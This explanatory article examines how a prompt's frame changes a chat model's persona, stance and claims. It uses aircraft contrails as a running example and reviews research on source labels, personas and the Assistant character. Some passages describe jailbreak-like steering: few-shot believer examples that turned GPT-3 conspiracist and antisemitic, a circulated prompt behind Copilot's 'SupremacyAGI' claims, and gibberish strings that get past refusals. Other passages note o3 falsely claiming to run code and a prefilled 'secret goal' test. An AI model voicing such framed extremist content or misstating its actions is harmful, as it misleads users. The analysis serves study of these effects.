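# How the framing of a prompt changes the persona and content of a chat model

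## What a frame is and how its effect is measured

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes replies to messages. What it writes about a topic also depends on the rest of its input, such as instructions from a company, half an article pasted in by the user, or the tone of earlier replies. The *frame* is everything in the input, apart from the topic itself, that signals what kind of text is being written, who is writing it and for whom. Changing the frame can change the vocabulary of an answer, and sometimes also the position it takes and the facts it states. The same model can therefore produce a sober explanation in one frame and conspiracist or extremist text in another.

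### One question in three frames

One example is the question of whether the white trails behind aircraft are a secret spraying programme. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Information on Contrails from Aircraft*, the trails are ice crystals that form when water vapour in jet exhaust condenses on particles, often soot, and freezes. They evaporate within seconds or minutes in dry air but can last longer than a day in very humid air. Believers in "chemtrails" hold that the trails are chemicals or biological agents released to control minds, populations or the weather. *Quantifying expert consensus against the existence of a secret, large-scale atmospheric spraying* (2016) surveyed 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists, and 76 of them had encountered no evidence of such a programme.

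If a user asks a chat model directly about the trails behind aircraft, the model will usually give a short explanation. If the user instead supplies the title and first line of an encyclopedia entry on the trails, the model is likely to continue with impersonal paragraphs of definition and history. If the input is the first post of a conspiracist forum thread, whose writer has been watching the sky over town and wants to know what "they" are spraying, the natural continuation is a reply from another member, who may well agree.

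These outputs can differ in register (the vocabulary, tone and habits of argument typical of a setting), in stance, in their factual claims and in whether the model answers at all. These four do not always change together. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which a model is told to talk like a pirate and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply is full of "matey" and "ye", but it still says that humans cannot eat helicopters.

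Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral on an issue, and it is separate from style. A forum member can use the thread's slang to call the chemtrail story nonsense, while an entry in encyclopedic prose can present the spraying as established fact. The encyclopedic entry is arguably worse, because its style gives the reader no reason to doubt the false claim.

Factual claims need a separate check because a text can take the right side for a wrong reason. For example, a reply might reject the chemtrail conspiracy theory on the false ground that real contrails always vanish within minutes. Willingness to answer also needs its own check, because a model that declines to write the forum reply has taken no position on aircraft trails.

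### From predicting text to holding a chat

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If *c* is the context, meaning everything in the input so far, the probability of an answer made of the tokens *y₁* to *yₙ* is

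P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The topic and the frame are both part of *c*, and the formula does not separate them. Because the picks are random, the same context can produce different answers on different runs.

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this first phase, pre-training, as practice at predicting what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. A base model does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with requests for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. If the prompt labels the question as a user's and ends with a label for an assistant, the model supplies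 the answer.

*Post-training* turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. A *persona* is the character whose words the model is producing, with its beliefs, aims and manner. Post-training produces a default persona, the *Assistant persona*, which is one of many the model can voice.

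Chat software stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role. The system message comes first and holds instructions, and user and assistant turns alternate after it. Before the messages reach the model, a template joins them into one sequence, with markers showing where each begins and whose turn it is. Hugging Face describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The sequence normally ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, which the model then continues. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the gpt-oss format shows a complete input in which the instructions, tool descriptions, a user's question about the weather and the opening of the reply form one string.

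The role labels do not always show who wrote the text. The *system message* is usually written by the *operator*, the company or person who builds a product on the model. (OpenAI calls the operator a developer and keeps the label "system" for its own messages.) Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to assume by default that the operator is not watching the conversation live and that users may not be able to see what the operator wrote. A user turn contains what the user typed and anything the user pasted in. Assistant turns normally come from the model, but OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, notes that developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never generated. Developers can also write the first words of a reply and let the model finish it. When a ChatGPT conversation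 grows too long, the software drops part of the history, perhaps without the user's knowledge.

The model receives all of this as one text, though the parts need not carry equal weight. OpenAI wants its models to put an operator's instructions above a user's and to give no authority to instructions in quoted material. But a forum thread quoted in a user's message is still part of the context from which the model predicts its reply.

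### Continuing a text, playing a character, writing on request

When someone reports that a chatbot "said" aircraft are spraying the population, the report could describe quite different events.

The model may have been continuing someone else's document. If the context is a forum thread, the model writes what the next poster would say, and Marks and colleagues point out that predicting such a discussion involves simulating the participants, with their goals and writing styles. A base model only continues documents. A chat model can do this too, for example when a user pastes in an unfinished text and asks for the rest.

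A prompt may also assign the model a persona. *Claude's Constitution* gives the mild example of an operator who has Claude appear as "Aria from TechCorp". An operator can assign a viewpoint without giving the model a name. In one OpenAI example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved reply is a plain no, with an argument. The commentary adds that the user may not know that the developer has replaced the neutral default.

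A third possibility is that a user asked for a piece of writing. If a user asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, OpenAI wants the model to write it, and counts it as a violation if the model refuses because height limits could keep cities from growing sustainably. Askell and Carlsmith call the statements in such writing performative, because the user and the model both know they are not the model's own views. If the user posts the essay online, later readers may not know that.

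A reply about aircraft trails means something different in each of these situations. If the model is continuing a text, the reply is a guess at what a forum member would write next. If the model was assigned a persona, the reply shows that it followed an instruction, and if a user requested an essay, the reply shows that the model will argue one side. Users who ask sincerely and cannot see that an operator has assigned the persona are most at risk of being misled. The cases overlap, since a user can request a story whose narrator posts on a conspiracist forum.

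If a prompt sets no persona and doesn't ask for one-sided writing, the October 2025 Model Spec's default is to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, using evidence from reliable sources. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to the aircraft-trails question when the user's wording assumes the spraying is happening.

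### Measuring the effect of a frame

A framing effect is the difference in a model's answers that comes from the frame alone. To measure it, a tester holds the topic fixed, changes only the frame, collects many answers under each version and scores them. If the score records whether an answer endorses the spraying claim, the effect of moving from frame A to frame B on topic *t* is

effect = P(endorses | B, t) − P(endorses | A, t).

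The tester estimates each probability from the share of answers that endorse the claim. In an invented example, if 3 of 100 replies to the direct question endorsed the claim and 40 of 100 forum continuations did, the effect would be 37 percentage points.

It is hard to change a prompt's framing without also changing the question. "Do aircraft spray chemicals?" is a different question from "Are aircraft trails a secret spraying programme?" The answer to the first is yes, because low-flying propeller planes spray crops and drop fire retardant, as EPA explains. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that when two paraphrases might legitimately mean different things, different answers are not evidence of failure. Its remedy is to use minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and to specify the correct pattern of answers in advance.

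*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) uses an unusually clean version of this design. It places a statement, such as the false sum 5 × 16 = 96, in the input under five conditions. The statement and the closing request to check the work are byte-for-byte identical across conditions, and only the role label around the statement changes.

Realistic frames rarely differ in only one feature. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will produce fallacious rhetoric, compares a direct request with versions in which, for example, the user claims to be running a political campaign. Its frames differ in role, output format, stated intent and whether they name a target, so the paper attributes the effect to the structure of the request as a whole. The forum thread about aircraft trails has the same problem, because if its first post asserts that the spraying is real, a conspiracist reply could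 come from the forum setting or from the assertion. To tell these apart, a tester would also need a forum post that leaves the question open and an encyclopedia opening that asserts the spraying.

The number of answers matters because the model's output is partly random. If the true rate of endorsement is 10%, an estimate from 100 independent answers has a standard error of three percentage points. With ten answers, the standard error is more than nine points. Repeating a single prompt doesn't show whether the result depends on its wording. *FramingQA* (2026) criticises existing tests for asking a question once, in one phrasing. It keeps the evidence fixed and asks in many phrasings, both plain and negated, and its strictest score gives credit only when the model gets every variant right.

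Either people or another language model can score the answers. In part of *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models write at most 50 words in response to a political prompt, and three judge models place each text on a five-point stance scale. The judges receive each text without its frame or the name of the model that wrote it. The score is the median of their ratings, and human annotators check a subset. Hiding the frame matters because a judge told that a text came from a conspiracist prompt may read conspiracy into it. Even with the frame hidden, a text written as a forum reply tends to look like one, and a judge can mistake its register for its stance.

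Judges can also fail more often under one frame than another. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research prompts, had this problem with a model called R1. R1 wrote its longest reasoning under one framing, and the judge model most often failed to classify those long texts. These failures made R1's behaviour appear to reverse when it had not.

Refusals should be counted separately from answers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) puts non-compliant responses in a third category, beside the two choices it offers. If 60 of 100 forum prompts draw a refusal and 20 of the other 40 answers endorse the spraying claim, the endorsement rate is 20% of prompts or 50% of answers, and a reader needs to know which is reported. *Framing the Narrative* resubmits some prompts up to five times after a refusal or an unreadable answer, so it reports first-attempt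 refusals separately. With six attempts, a model that refused 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, would still answer about 88% of prompts. Some refusals may also come from a separate filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model, which is how *RefusalBench* explains some of the refusals it recorded.

### Why one screenshot proves little

A genuine screenshot of a chatbot endorsing the spraying claim shows that the system can produce such a reply, but not how often or in what frame. The system message is out of view, earlier turns may be too, and a developer may have written some of the "assistant" text. In February 2024, Microsoft's Copilot told users that its name was SupremacyAGI and that it was their master. According to Understanding AI, the name and the talk of worship came from a prompt that users were passing around. A screenshot of the reply alone would omit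 the frame that produced it.

People also choose which answers to post, so posted answers are a poor guide to how often a model endorses a claim. If a model endorses the claim in 2% of its answers, a user who asks 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one endorsement. If a thousand people ask once each, about twenty will get one, and the other 980 have little reason to post anything.

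A screenshot of a sober answer is equally weak evidence that the model is sound. In either case, the useful next step is to rerun the same model many times, with and without the suspect frame. That may soon be impossible, since companies can change their models quickly. Microsoft patched the Copilot prompt within days.

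## How the apparent source of a text changes what a model predicts

A base model learned to predict text from very many writers, and a prompt seldom names the writer. The forum thread about aircraft trails gives only hints, such as its title, its talk of "they" and the tone of the first post. These hints fit some writers much better than others, and a model must use them to predict well, because a conspiracist and an atmospheric chemist would continue the thread differently.

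### The prediction as a weighted mixture

Let *a* stand for a possible source of the text, such as a person, a type of writer or a website. The probability of a continuation is then a weighted average over the sources:

P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(text | a, prompt).

The first factor is the weight of source *a*, the probability that *a* is the one writing, given the prompt. The second is the probability that *a* would go on with this particular text. The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

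P(a | prompt) = P(a) × P(prompt | a) ÷ P(prompt).

P(a) is the source's prior, its weight before taking the prompt into account. For a base model, it roughly reflects how much of the training text came from such a source. P(prompt | a) is the probability that the source would have written the prompt. Dividing by P(prompt) makes the weights add up to one. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the mixture for a training set with only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and note that a few Reddit-like sentences could tip a model into a "Reddit mode".

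The numbers in the following example are all invented. Divide the people who write about aircraft trails into conspiracists, with a prior of 0.02, and everyone else, with a prior of 0.98. A conspiracist claims in 70% of posts that the trails are a secret spraying programme, and other writers make the claim in 1%. With no hint about the writer, the probability of the false claim is

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

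Now suppose the prompt opens with a thread title that a conspiracist is 200 times likelier to write. The conspiracist's weight becomes

(0.02 × 200) ÷ (0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.80,

and the probability of the false claim becomes

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.56.

The title has raised the probability of the claim from about 2% to about 56%, although both groups make the claim as often as before. No title could raise it above 70%, because even a writer known to be a conspiracist makes the claim only 70% of the time. If a non-conspiracist is then ten times as likely as a conspiracist to write the next line of the post, the conspiracist's weight falls to about 29% and the probability of the claim to about 21%.

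With a weight of 80% on the conspiracist, most replies would be consistently conspiracist or consistently not, rather than four-fifths conspiracist. This is because each word the model writes becomes part of the context. If the reply opens with the false claim, which a conspiracist is 70 times more likely to make, the conspiracist's weight rises above 99%, and the rest of the reply will probably express the same view.

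*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) treats training text as the output of agents who each have beliefs and a style. Its example is an agent called "BBC", which holds that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. Because belief and style come from the same agent, a model can infer one from the other. Slang, capital letters or a forum's way of quoting earlier posts can therefore change the position a model expresses, even if the prompt makes no claim about the subject.

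### How literally to take the formula

The formula describes a model's predictions and can hold even if the model contains no list of authors. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) supplied much of the theory. It showed that models can learn from the examples in a prompt when their training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators of sequences. The model in effect infers which generator the examples came from. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same sum, and its hidden variable can be anything from a writing style to the settings of a mathematical task.

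Real models may depart from this averaging in at least two ways. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model picks the single likeliest source and ignores the others. With the invented numbers, it would then make the false claim 70% of the time instead of 56%. The difference would be larger if a conspiracist were only 40 times likelier than another writer to use the title. The conspiracist's weight would then be 45%, so averaging over both groups would give the claim a probability of 32%, while picking the likelier group would give 1%. A model that picks one source could therefore change its answer abruptly after a small change to the prompt.

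Models can also weigh evidence badly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with four options, and told them which option an independent predictor had chosen and how reliable that predictor was. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its choice should have no effect. If the predictor is right 0% of the time, a model should rule out the option it chose. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. They also moved further for a predictor with 1% reliability than for one with 5%. A warning that a source is worthless may therefore fail to cancel its influence, and Bayes' rule is best read as an idealisation of how models use evidence.

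### Labels that name the source

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a model on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training passage began with a control code that labeled the collection it came from, so the model did not have to infer the source from hints. The collections included Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, Amazon reviews, news and 45 subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit. The forum r/conspiracy had its own code, "Conspiracy".

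The model learned p(x | c), where *c* is the code and *x* the text, which corresponds to the second factor of the mixture. A user could choose the source by typing its code instead of imitating its style. Given the same opening about anarchism, the model wrote a definition and a history under the Wikipedia code, but a speech in favour of anarchism under the code for books. The code had changed the stance as well as the register.

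Labels could also change the facts in the generated text. For ordinary web pages the label was the page's address, and the model could also generate text from addresses that had never existed. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and varied the year in it. The story was about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. They printed only one sample for each address, so these outputs don't show how reliably the labels had this effect.

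The model could also work in the opposite direction and estimate which source a given text came from:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c).

This is Bayes' rule again, and p(c | x) is the weight from the mixture formula. Keskar and colleagues first set each code's prior by the size of its collection, but the largest collections dominated the results, so the researchers gave every code the same prior. The ranking then depends only on how well the text fits each source. Equal priors make rare sources look more probable than they are. In the aircraft example, equal priors would raise the conspiracist's weight from 80% to above 99%.

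The statements they tested included two about global warming, each with and without a full stop. The table lists the three sources that CTRL ranked highest for each version.

| "Global warming is …" | With a full stop | Without a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| "… a lie" | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
| "… a real phenomenon" | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

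Removing the full stop from the false statement changed its apparent source. The list no longer included r/conspiracy, but it now included r/eli5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. One plausible reason is that a line without a full stop looks like the title of a post or the first half of a longer sentence.

The forum r/science appears in all four lists, for both the false statement and the true one. People who argue about a claim repeat it, so a forum's text can contain both the claim and its denial. The ranking shows where similar language occurred in the training data, and Keskar and colleagues warn that it does not measure truth.

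Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, measured how much the codes affected CTRL's output. They collected 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies, and had several models complete them. They ran CTRL with three codes: the Wikipedia code; an opinion code from r/changemyview, where people post a view and invite others to argue against it; and a thoughts code from r/showerthoughts, a forum for passing observations. Automatic classifiers then scored the completions.

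One classifier measured regard, which is whether a text puts a person or group in a good or bad light.

| Completions with negative regard | Wikipedia code | Opinion code | Thoughts code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings about African Americans | 25.0% | 34.1% | 32.0% |
| Openings about European Americans | 25.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| Openings about male actors | 7.3% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Openings about female actors | 5.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% |

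Compared with the Wikipedia code, the forum codes raised the share of negative completions in every row. The rise was about seven to nine percentage points for the two racial groups, which differed from each other by less than one point under any code. The forum codes also produced more positive completions.

Toxic text, such as abuse, threats and obscenity, made up less than 0.5% of the texts overall, although the forum codes produced more of it than the Wikipedia code. In the set on political ideologies, the opinion code led to one toxic completion and the thoughts code to two. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that models seldom write toxic text unless something in the prompt triggers it, or that the classifier, which was trained on social media comments, missed some cases. The prompts may also have reduced the effect of the codes, because every opening came from Wikipedia and so suggested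 an encyclopedia even when the code named a forum. Neither forum was extremist, and *BOLD* did not test the r/conspiracy code.

### Examples that stand in for a label

Most models have no control codes, but a *few-shot prompt*, which contains a few examples for the model to continue in the same manner, can have a similar effect. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) used such prompts on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year. They worked at a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

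McGuffie and Newhouse first asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret elite and a supposed government insider who exposes it. Without examples, GPT-3 gave mostly neutral answers that attributed QAnon's claims to QAnon. When asked whether QAnon really was a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence for this. McGuffie and Newhouse then put three question-and-answer pairs before the same questions, with the answers written in the voice of a believer. GPT-3 now answered that QAnon was an insider and presented the conspiracy as fact. It also answered that QAnon was not antisemitic, although without the examples it had answered that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments.

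The register hardly changed, as both sets of answers were short, plain replies in the same format. The slant also spread to subjects that the three examples had not mentioned. For example, when asked about vaccines, GPT-3 gave false conspiracist answers. This fits the mixture formula, because the examples are strong evidence that a believer is writing, and someone who believes one such theory is more likely to believe others.

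Forum threads had the same effect. McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 a thread from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017. GPT-3 continued the thread with posts by several users, who wrote in different voices and shared the forum's antisemitism. It also wrote opening posts for new threads, based on one-line descriptions of subjects that suited the forum. In another test, after only two real antisemitic comments in Russian, GPT-3 responded to English descriptions with antisemitic comments in Russian.

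A year earlier, their centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of additional training to make the previous model, GPT-2, write extremist manifestos, and afterwards everything it wrote sounded like one. With GPT-3, a page of text in the prompt was enough, and a different page would produce a different ideology.

McGuffie and Newhouse did not measure how often any of this happens, and they had no scoring system. They took their published outputs from the first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid choosing only the most striking ones. This makes very rare flukes unlikely, but a reply that appears in 30% of runs still has a 51% chance of turning up in two attempts. The three examples in their prompt supplied conspiracist content as well as a conspiracist voice, and one of GPT-3's answers repeats a sentence from them word for word, so some of the change may have been copying. GPT-3 was also a base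 model at the time, with no default Assistant persona, so the results do not carry over directly to today's chatbots.

### Web addresses as labels

A web address placed above a question identifies a source without making a claim about the topic, so it is a cleaner frame than three slanted answers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, a method of training models with such labels. For the first 90% of training, each document came with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% left out the labels so that the finished model would also work without them. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

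Gao and colleagues then put different site names in front of test questions. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and another was Fact Monster, a trivia site. The questions and the model stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of right answers on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | No label | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
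| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the trivia site label raised the score by 6.2 points and the 4chan label lowered it by 1.1, so the trivia site accounts for most of the 7.3-point gap between them. With 1,000 questions per test, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 4chan label still lowered the score on all four tests, but never by more than three points. The tests recorded which option the model chose, so they do not show what it would have written in a 4chan thread.

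Labels barely changed the scores of an ordinary model of the same size, trained without them, on the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each of ten tests, such as a quiz site for the questions on everyday knowledge, and gave the same addresses to both models. The MeCo model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8, a change no larger than the variation they found when they repeated the last part of its training. There is therefore little reason to expect that typing the name of a reputable site above a question will make the answer of a model trained in the usual way more accurate.

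In another test, the ordinary model did respond to a label. Each model wrote 4,096 short texts from an empty prompt and another 4,096 after the label en.wikipedia.org, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. The Wikipedia label lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, but more for the MeCo model. The mixture formula may explain why the ordinary model responded to the label here but not in the ten tests. An empty prompt gives no hint about the source, so one site name can shift the weights a lot. In the ten tests, each question followed five worked examples, which already showed what kind of text would come next.

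Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, provide some support for this explanation, because their labels supplied information the questions left out. They asked questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and put the country and continent in the prompt. They then changed the place and recorded how often the model's preference among the answers moved in the right direction for both countries. This happened for 21.4% of the question pairs in a model with 3 billion parameters that had never seen such labels in training, and for 24.1% in a matching model that had trained with them. Most of the effect thus came from the label in the prompt rather than the special training. At 1 billion parameters the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. A larger model may be better at using a source label, whether the label makes its answers more or less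 accurate.

### Which labels work

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text labelled with full web addresses, scores for educational quality, or topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". Only the web addresses made training more efficient, and the benefit appeared only when the test prompts included worked examples. Their own version of MeCo did no better than ordinary training; both averaged 46.7. They say differences in data, models and test software may explain why their result differs from the original. The evidence that MeCo speeds up training is therefore weaker than the original results suggest.

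For steering what a model writes, the topic and format labels worked well. Fan and colleagues also found a way to exaggerate a label's effect. They computed the model's scores for the next token with and without the label and then enlarged the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

If γ is 0 the label has no effect, and if γ is 1 it has its normal effect. Higher values exaggerate the effect beyond anything the model would predict on its own. The researchers labelled a prompt as a personal blog about fashion and had a model complete a sentence on why Julius Caesar was assassinated. In the completion at γ = 1, the assassins feared that he threatened their power, and the text then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2 he was killed because of his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4 because he wore too much jewellery. In this example, the label at normal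 strength changed the subject of the text, but the explanation for the assassination changed only when the label's effect was exaggerated.

Website addresses used in the same exaggerated way changed what a model stated about Paris. Given the address of a medical news site, it completed "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries, including insulin and X-rays, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. The *New York Times* address led to a numbered list of plain factual statements, including the false claim that Paris is the largest city in Europe. The Reddit address led to chat about food, nightlife and film. Each address made the model write more like such a site and add details that sounded right for it, but none made the model more truthful.

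Models trained without source labels sometimes responded to them too. In a test with 50 history prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated one such model's continuations 4.9 out of 10 without a label and 5.6 with the web address of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. On health prompts, the address of a medical news site lowered the model's rating from 8.0 to 7.8. The effect of a label on such a model thus seems to vary with the subject and the site.

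The follow-up paper *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revised the finding that only web addresses speed up training. Fine-grained quality scores and topic labels also helped. A three-level quality score gave no benefit, but a version at least ten times finer worked about as well as web addresses. This agrees with a surprising result from the MeCo experiments, in which Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with a random string and lost none of the benefit. To speed up training, a label apparently has to sort documents into small groups but does not have to mean anything. By contrast, an invented address, such as a made-up quiz site, can steer a model only if the model has learned what the words in site names usually indicate.

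Developers have begun to use source labels in large models too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model whose training examples began with a readable note of the content type, language, domain and source, which was meant to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues did not examine how their labels interact with post-training. Later tests on chat models mostly assign a voice through the system message instead.

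### Separating the source from the text

Labels can also mislead a model about text it is only supposed to assess. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested five fact-checking models on packs of evidence with trust labels on the sources. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the evidence. When the swap lowered the trust level, the models became less confident and asked for more searches. When it raised the level, they did the opposite. This held in 49 of 50 comparisons for each measure.

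Lower trust in the evidence, even in all of it, is a reason to be less sure but not to conclude the opposite. Yet the swap reversed some verdicts, from "supports" to "refutes" or the other way around. In one model, 74% of these reversals came from packs where the swap had lowered the trust level of every high-trust source at once.

Castillo and colleagues propose specifying the source separately from the text. In an ordinary model, they point out, whoever writes the context controls the weights in the mixture, including a stranger whose forum post the user has pasted in. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives a description of the coming text through a separate channel, as a selection from 844 features, some marked as present and others as absent. The part of the model that generates text can read this channel but cannot change it. If an operator sets the channel, a forum-like sentence in the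 prompt should have much less influence on the kind of text that follows. In their tests, Mancelle-3B kept to its setting under adversarial prompts that overcame the steering of comparable open models.

The protection works only if someone sets the channel. Otherwise the model predicts the features of the next passage from the text so far, so a conspiracist thread can again influence that passage.

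## The Assistant as one persona among many

Unlike a base model, a chat model has a default character, the Assistant. If a user pastes in the forum thread about aircraft trails and asks whether it is right, the model will usually reply as the Assistant and explain that the trails are ice crystals. Enough of the right context can still make the same model write as another character. This is probably because post-training made the Assistant the most likely speaker without removing the other characters the model had learned to imitate.

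### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out this explanation as a theory, the persona selection model. According to this theory, a model learns a distribution over personas in pre-training, based on the real people, fictional characters and robots in its training text. This distribution already includes guesses about any speaker labelled "Assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then supplies evidence about that speaker. Training on an example input and reply gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have replied that way and less to the rest.

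The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the prompt affect which version of the Assistant appears. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves, so asking what the Assistant would do is a good way to predict the chatbot's behaviour.

The theory applies the mixture formula to chat models. In an invented example, the odds after post-training are 10,000 to 1 against a conspiracist voice in the assistant's turn. A thread title that fits a conspiracist 200 times better than it fits the alternatives cuts the odds to 50 to 1, giving the conspiracist a weight of about 2%. A second, independent cue of the same strength makes the odds 4 to 1 in the conspiracist's favour, a weight of 80%. A cue that would transform a base model's output may therefore have almost no effect on a chat model unless the prompt contains other such cues.

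Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the Assistant may vary with context and that post-training can teach skills, such as the syntax for using software tools, that no character in the training text had. A chat model can also stop playing the Assistant altogether. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with code, apparently because the input looked like part of a program.

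In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a text, and the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as simulators of many characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that role play is a useful way to understand chatbots. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never fully specified the assistant character, and that models fill the gaps with patterns from their training text.

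### Evidence and awkward cases

If the Assistant is built from characters in the training text, it should sometimes resemble them in ways no developer wanted. Marks and colleagues give several examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook.

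In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The test shows that the model drew on that writing, but it doesn't show that the model had the goal, because the researchers' words had already supplied the idea of a secret.

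Training can also change the Assistant through statements alone. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The theory may also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. It may also explain why inoculation prompting, which openly requests the bad behaviour during training, can prevent this generalisation.

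Other evidence comes from inside the models. For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature was active both when the Assistant faced an ethical dilemma and when the model processed stories about characters who faced one. Other features were active on text in which people were sarcastic or secretive, and when researchers added these features to the activations, the Assistant became sarcastic or secretive. The model thus seems to represent the Assistant with the same concepts it uses for other characters.

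Autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the chat model made from it. Marks and colleagues caution that concepts carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to recognise, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Post-training adds some new features, often for refusals or chat-template markers, but in one study they were under 1% of the total.

Some behaviour fits the theory badly. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make models comply with requests they normally refuse, though gibberish would not persuade any ordinary character. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still portraying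 the Assistant in these cases, but badly, like a novelist who mistakenly gives a character a false fact.

That reply is reasonable in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any behaviour that no human would show can be put down to a poor performance of the persona. Most of the evidence was also known before Marks and colleagues wrote the theory down. Predictions made in advance, such as which traits a model will pick up from a new set of training examples, would test it better.

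### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where the Assistant lies relative to other personas in three openly available chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

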